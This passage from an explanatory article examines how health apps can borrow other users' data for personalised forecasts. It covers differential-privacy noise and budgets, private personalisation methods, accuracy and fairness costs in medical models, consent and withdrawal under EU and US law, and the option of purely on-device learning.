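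| Peers | Difference from her | Squared error without noise | Noise scale | Squared error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 bpm | 0.9 | 27 bpm | 8.9 |
| 30 | 2 bpm | 2.8 | 2.7 bpm | 6.0 |
| 300 | 3 bpm | 4.5 | 0.27 bpm | 4.5 |

The three closest peers are by far the best choice when no noise is added. Adding noise makes them almost useless but leaves the 300 peers nearly as useful as before.

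Narrowing the range to 20 bpm would cut the noise for three peers to 6.7 bpm, still more than twice the typical error of her own mean. It would also distort the data of unusual people. With a range of 50 to 70 bpm, the app would record a runner's 45 bpm as 50.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Some systems protect only a single record, such as one day. If the man has 365 days of readings, changing one day moves the average of three peers by at most 0.07 bpm, so noise of that size is enough to hide the change. But it doesn't hide his usual heart rate, because someone who knows the other two averages could still work out his to within about 0.2 bpm. Most people would expect protection for health data to cover everything a person contributes.

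Each additional result released from the man's records also weakens his privacy. If 20 people's models each release a result based on his records at an ε of 1, the basic guarantee against somebody who collects all 20 has an ε of 20. More careful accounting gives a lower total when there are many small releases. To keep his total at 1 under the basic rule, the app would have to limit each model to an ε of 0.05, and the noise for 300 peers would rise from 0.27 to 5.3 bpm. Refitting one model every day has the same effect. A man with common traits could closely match hundreds of users, so he would reach his limit first.

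### Learning from everyone once

An app can avoid this repeated loss by making one private calculation from everybody's data and letting each user personalise the result on their own device. In *Differentially Private Model Personalization* (2021), Jain, Rush and colleagues proved how well this can work for linear regression.

They assume everyone's coefficients are different mixtures of a few shared patterns. With ten inputs and two patterns, the woman needs to estimate two numbers from her own data instead of ten. By the formula in the first section, fitting ten useless inputs to 13 pairs of days multiplies the expected squared error by 11, while fitting two multiplies it by 1.2.

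The algorithm starts with a rough private estimate of the patterns. Each person fits their own mixture to the current patterns, then a central calculation updates the patterns with added noise, and the two steps can repeat. Finally, the server publishes the patterns, and each person fits a last mixture that nobody else sees. When people's mixtures are well spread out, the average extra error is at most about

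*d*³*r*⁵/(ε²*n*²) + σ²*r*/*m*

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of inputs, *r* the number of patterns, *n* the number of people, *m* the number of records per person and σ² the noise in the outcome. The first term is the cost of privacy, and ten times as many people reduce it a hundredfold. The second is the cost of estimating *r* personal numbers from *m* records, which other people's data can't reduce.

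The privacy guarantee covers each person's whole dataset and holds for any data, but the accuracy result assumes independent, normally distributed inputs and patterns that fit everyone exactly. The woman's inputs are related, and her days resemble one another. The accuracy result also requires many people. In a simulation of 50,000 artificial users with ten records each, the method came close to the non-private version at an ε of about 5, and clearly beat both personal-only models and a single private model for everyone. With 200 users, the first term of the bound would be 62,500 times as large.

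*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) presents a federated version that allows a wider range of input distributions, which can differ between people. Under some conditions, it also reduces the privacy term by a factor of roughly *d* × *r*, or 20 in the woman's case. Phones send updates to a server, which adds the noise, so the man is protected from other users but has to trust the server unless the developer adds secure aggregation.

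Synthetic peers are another way to limit privacy loss to one training run. A developer trains a generator on real histories, then uses the artificial people it produces as peers. Without differential privacy, the generator may copy a real person, especially from a small group. If its training data include only two night workers, its artificial night workers will probably look like one of them, or it may produce none. If the developer trains the generator with differential privacy that protects each person's entire history, the app can use its output in any number of models without further privacy loss. But the added noise blurs small groups and unusual histories, so the woman's closest synthetic peer may resemble her less than her closest real one.

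### What the noise costs in health data

To train a neural network with differential privacy, developers usually limit how much any one record can change the model at each step, then add random noise. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. The table shows the AUROC of the logistic regressions for intensive care and a neural network for the X-rays.

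| Prediction | Without privacy | With strong privacy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Stay longer than three days | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Need for drugs to raise blood pressure | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.8 |

The losses were largest for rare outcomes, because the training method limits the influence of unusual records. The X-ray model did no better than chance. However, its AUROC had already fallen to 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, which guarantees practically no privacy. Much of the loss therefore probably came from the training procedure and its settings.

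Later results support that reading. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, the published version of the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, covers 74 studies and finds that chest X-ray models can tolerate the noise fairly well. With good pretraining and suitable networks, performance could remain clinically acceptable at an ε of about 10, but at about 1, training often failed or accuracy fell sharply. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, another review, describes a breast-cancer model that had 96.1% accuracy at an ε of about 1.9, compared with 96.0% for a central model without differential privacy. That dataset was balanced, but studies of unbalanced data or data with many variables reported losses of 5% to 10% at similar levels of privacy.

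Noise also affects federated systems. In a three-hospital study, *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (2026), adding noise to the updates made it harder for an attacker who controlled the server to reconstruct patients' data, but it also made sepsis predictions worse.

Privacy protections tend to reduce accuracy more for small groups. In the earlier pool of 40 people, two worked nights. At an ε of 1, releasing the average heart rate would require noise of about 2 bpm for the 38 day workers and 40 bpm for the two night workers. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives a general lower bound on unfairness proportional to 1/(ε√(*np*)), where *p* is the group's share of *n* people. The bound is about three times as high for a group making up 5% of the data as for one making up half.

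Suriyakumar and colleagues found that, with strong privacy, the records of Black patients in the training data became less helpful for predicting the outcomes of other Black patients. The usual comparisons of accuracy between groups did not reveal this, because the predictions were poor for everyone. Yet small or disadvantaged groups may need protection most. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* found that, in an emergency-department dataset, patients with Medicaid, the US insurance scheme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the records most exposed to membership inference as in the whole dataset.

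### Permission to use someone's records

None of these methods shows whether the man has agreed to lend his data. He may have signed up to get forecasts of his own mood, and whether that agreement covers using his data in the woman's model depends on where he lives and who holds the records.

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection, whether a hospital or a watch company holds it. A company that relies on consent needs explicit consent for specified purposes, and forecasting a stranger's mood is a different purpose from forecasting the user's own. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if people can't agree to each use separately where that would be appropriate, so one "I agree" button for both uses would be a weak basis. Hospitals can also rely on other grounds, such as providing care or scientific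 research, if they meet the conditions in EU or national law.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, adds another route. Researchers and companies will be able to apply for permits to use hospital records and data from wellness apps without asking each person, though people can opt out. One permitted purpose is improving care using other people's data, which closely matches borrowing from peers. Permit holders must work in a secure computing environment and may take out only anonymous results. Most of these rules are due to apply from March 2029.

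American rules depend much more on who holds the data. HIPAA covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that process data for them. They can use records for treatment without written permission, which the US health department interprets to include treating a different patient. Developing a model to produce general knowledge counts as research, which normally requires the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board unless the records are de-identified.

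HIPAA generally doesn't cover data from watches people buy for themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule, updated in 2024, requires many health apps to tell users if their data are disclosed without permission. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent for any use of health data not necessary for a service the consumer requested. Under that law, using the man's data for the woman's forecast would require his consent, because he didn't request the forecast.

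### What withdrawal requires

If the man changes his mind, the company can delete his history and stop choosing him as a peer, but the models already fitted to his records remain. Liu and colleagues say that federated learning lets people withdraw access to past and future data at any time. This is true of the records on his phone, but withdrawing them does not remove whatever the averaged model has already learned from them.

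Removing his influence means refitting every model that used his data, including the network that calculates similarity if it was trained on his data. The company can do this only if it has kept a list of those models. Copies of the models on other people's phones need updating too. In the Parkinson's system that stores some participants' records on every device, one withdrawal would mean deleting files in every home.

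Refitting can reveal his data. If the group average falls from 64 to 61 bpm when he leaves a group of three, anyone who sees both numbers can calculate that his average was 70 (3 × 64 − 2 × 61). Waiting to refit until several people have left would make his average harder to work out, but he would have to wait longer for his data to be removed from the group average.

The law does not always require a refit. Under the GDPR, people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of their data unlawful. They can also have their personal data erased if the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. Whether this right applies to a fitted model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that regulators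 must judge this case by case. A population average over 10,000 people would probably count as anonymous, while a nearest-neighbour model that stores three people's records clearly would not.

Under HIPAA, patients can revoke an authorisation except where the hospital has already acted on it. Opting out of the European Health Data Space will not affect permits issued earlier. People may therefore have less power to withdraw than a consent form leads them to expect, and the form should say what will happen to existing models.

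### Sharing nothing

The app can avoid all of this by fitting the woman's model on her phone, using only her own records. In *Personalization Improves Privacy–Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022) call such local learning "perfectly private" because no information about one person reaches another.

The loss in accuracy varies, from three percentage points relative to the best central model in the 15-person stress simulation to almost nine in the activity test by A V and colleagues. *Personalization of AI Using Personal Foundation Models* cites another stress study in which models trained only on a person's own data did significantly better than models that included other people's data.

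When an app is estimating an average, refusing to borrow other people's data reduces accuracy mostly at the start. In the first heart-rate example, it roughly doubles the woman's squared error after four days but hardly changes it after 36. The app could reduce this early error by starting from published averages, or from a model trained on volunteers who agreed to that use, while keeping every ordinary user's records on their own phone. An intensive-care patient doesn't have this option, because a model that predicts survival has to learn from other patients' outcomes.
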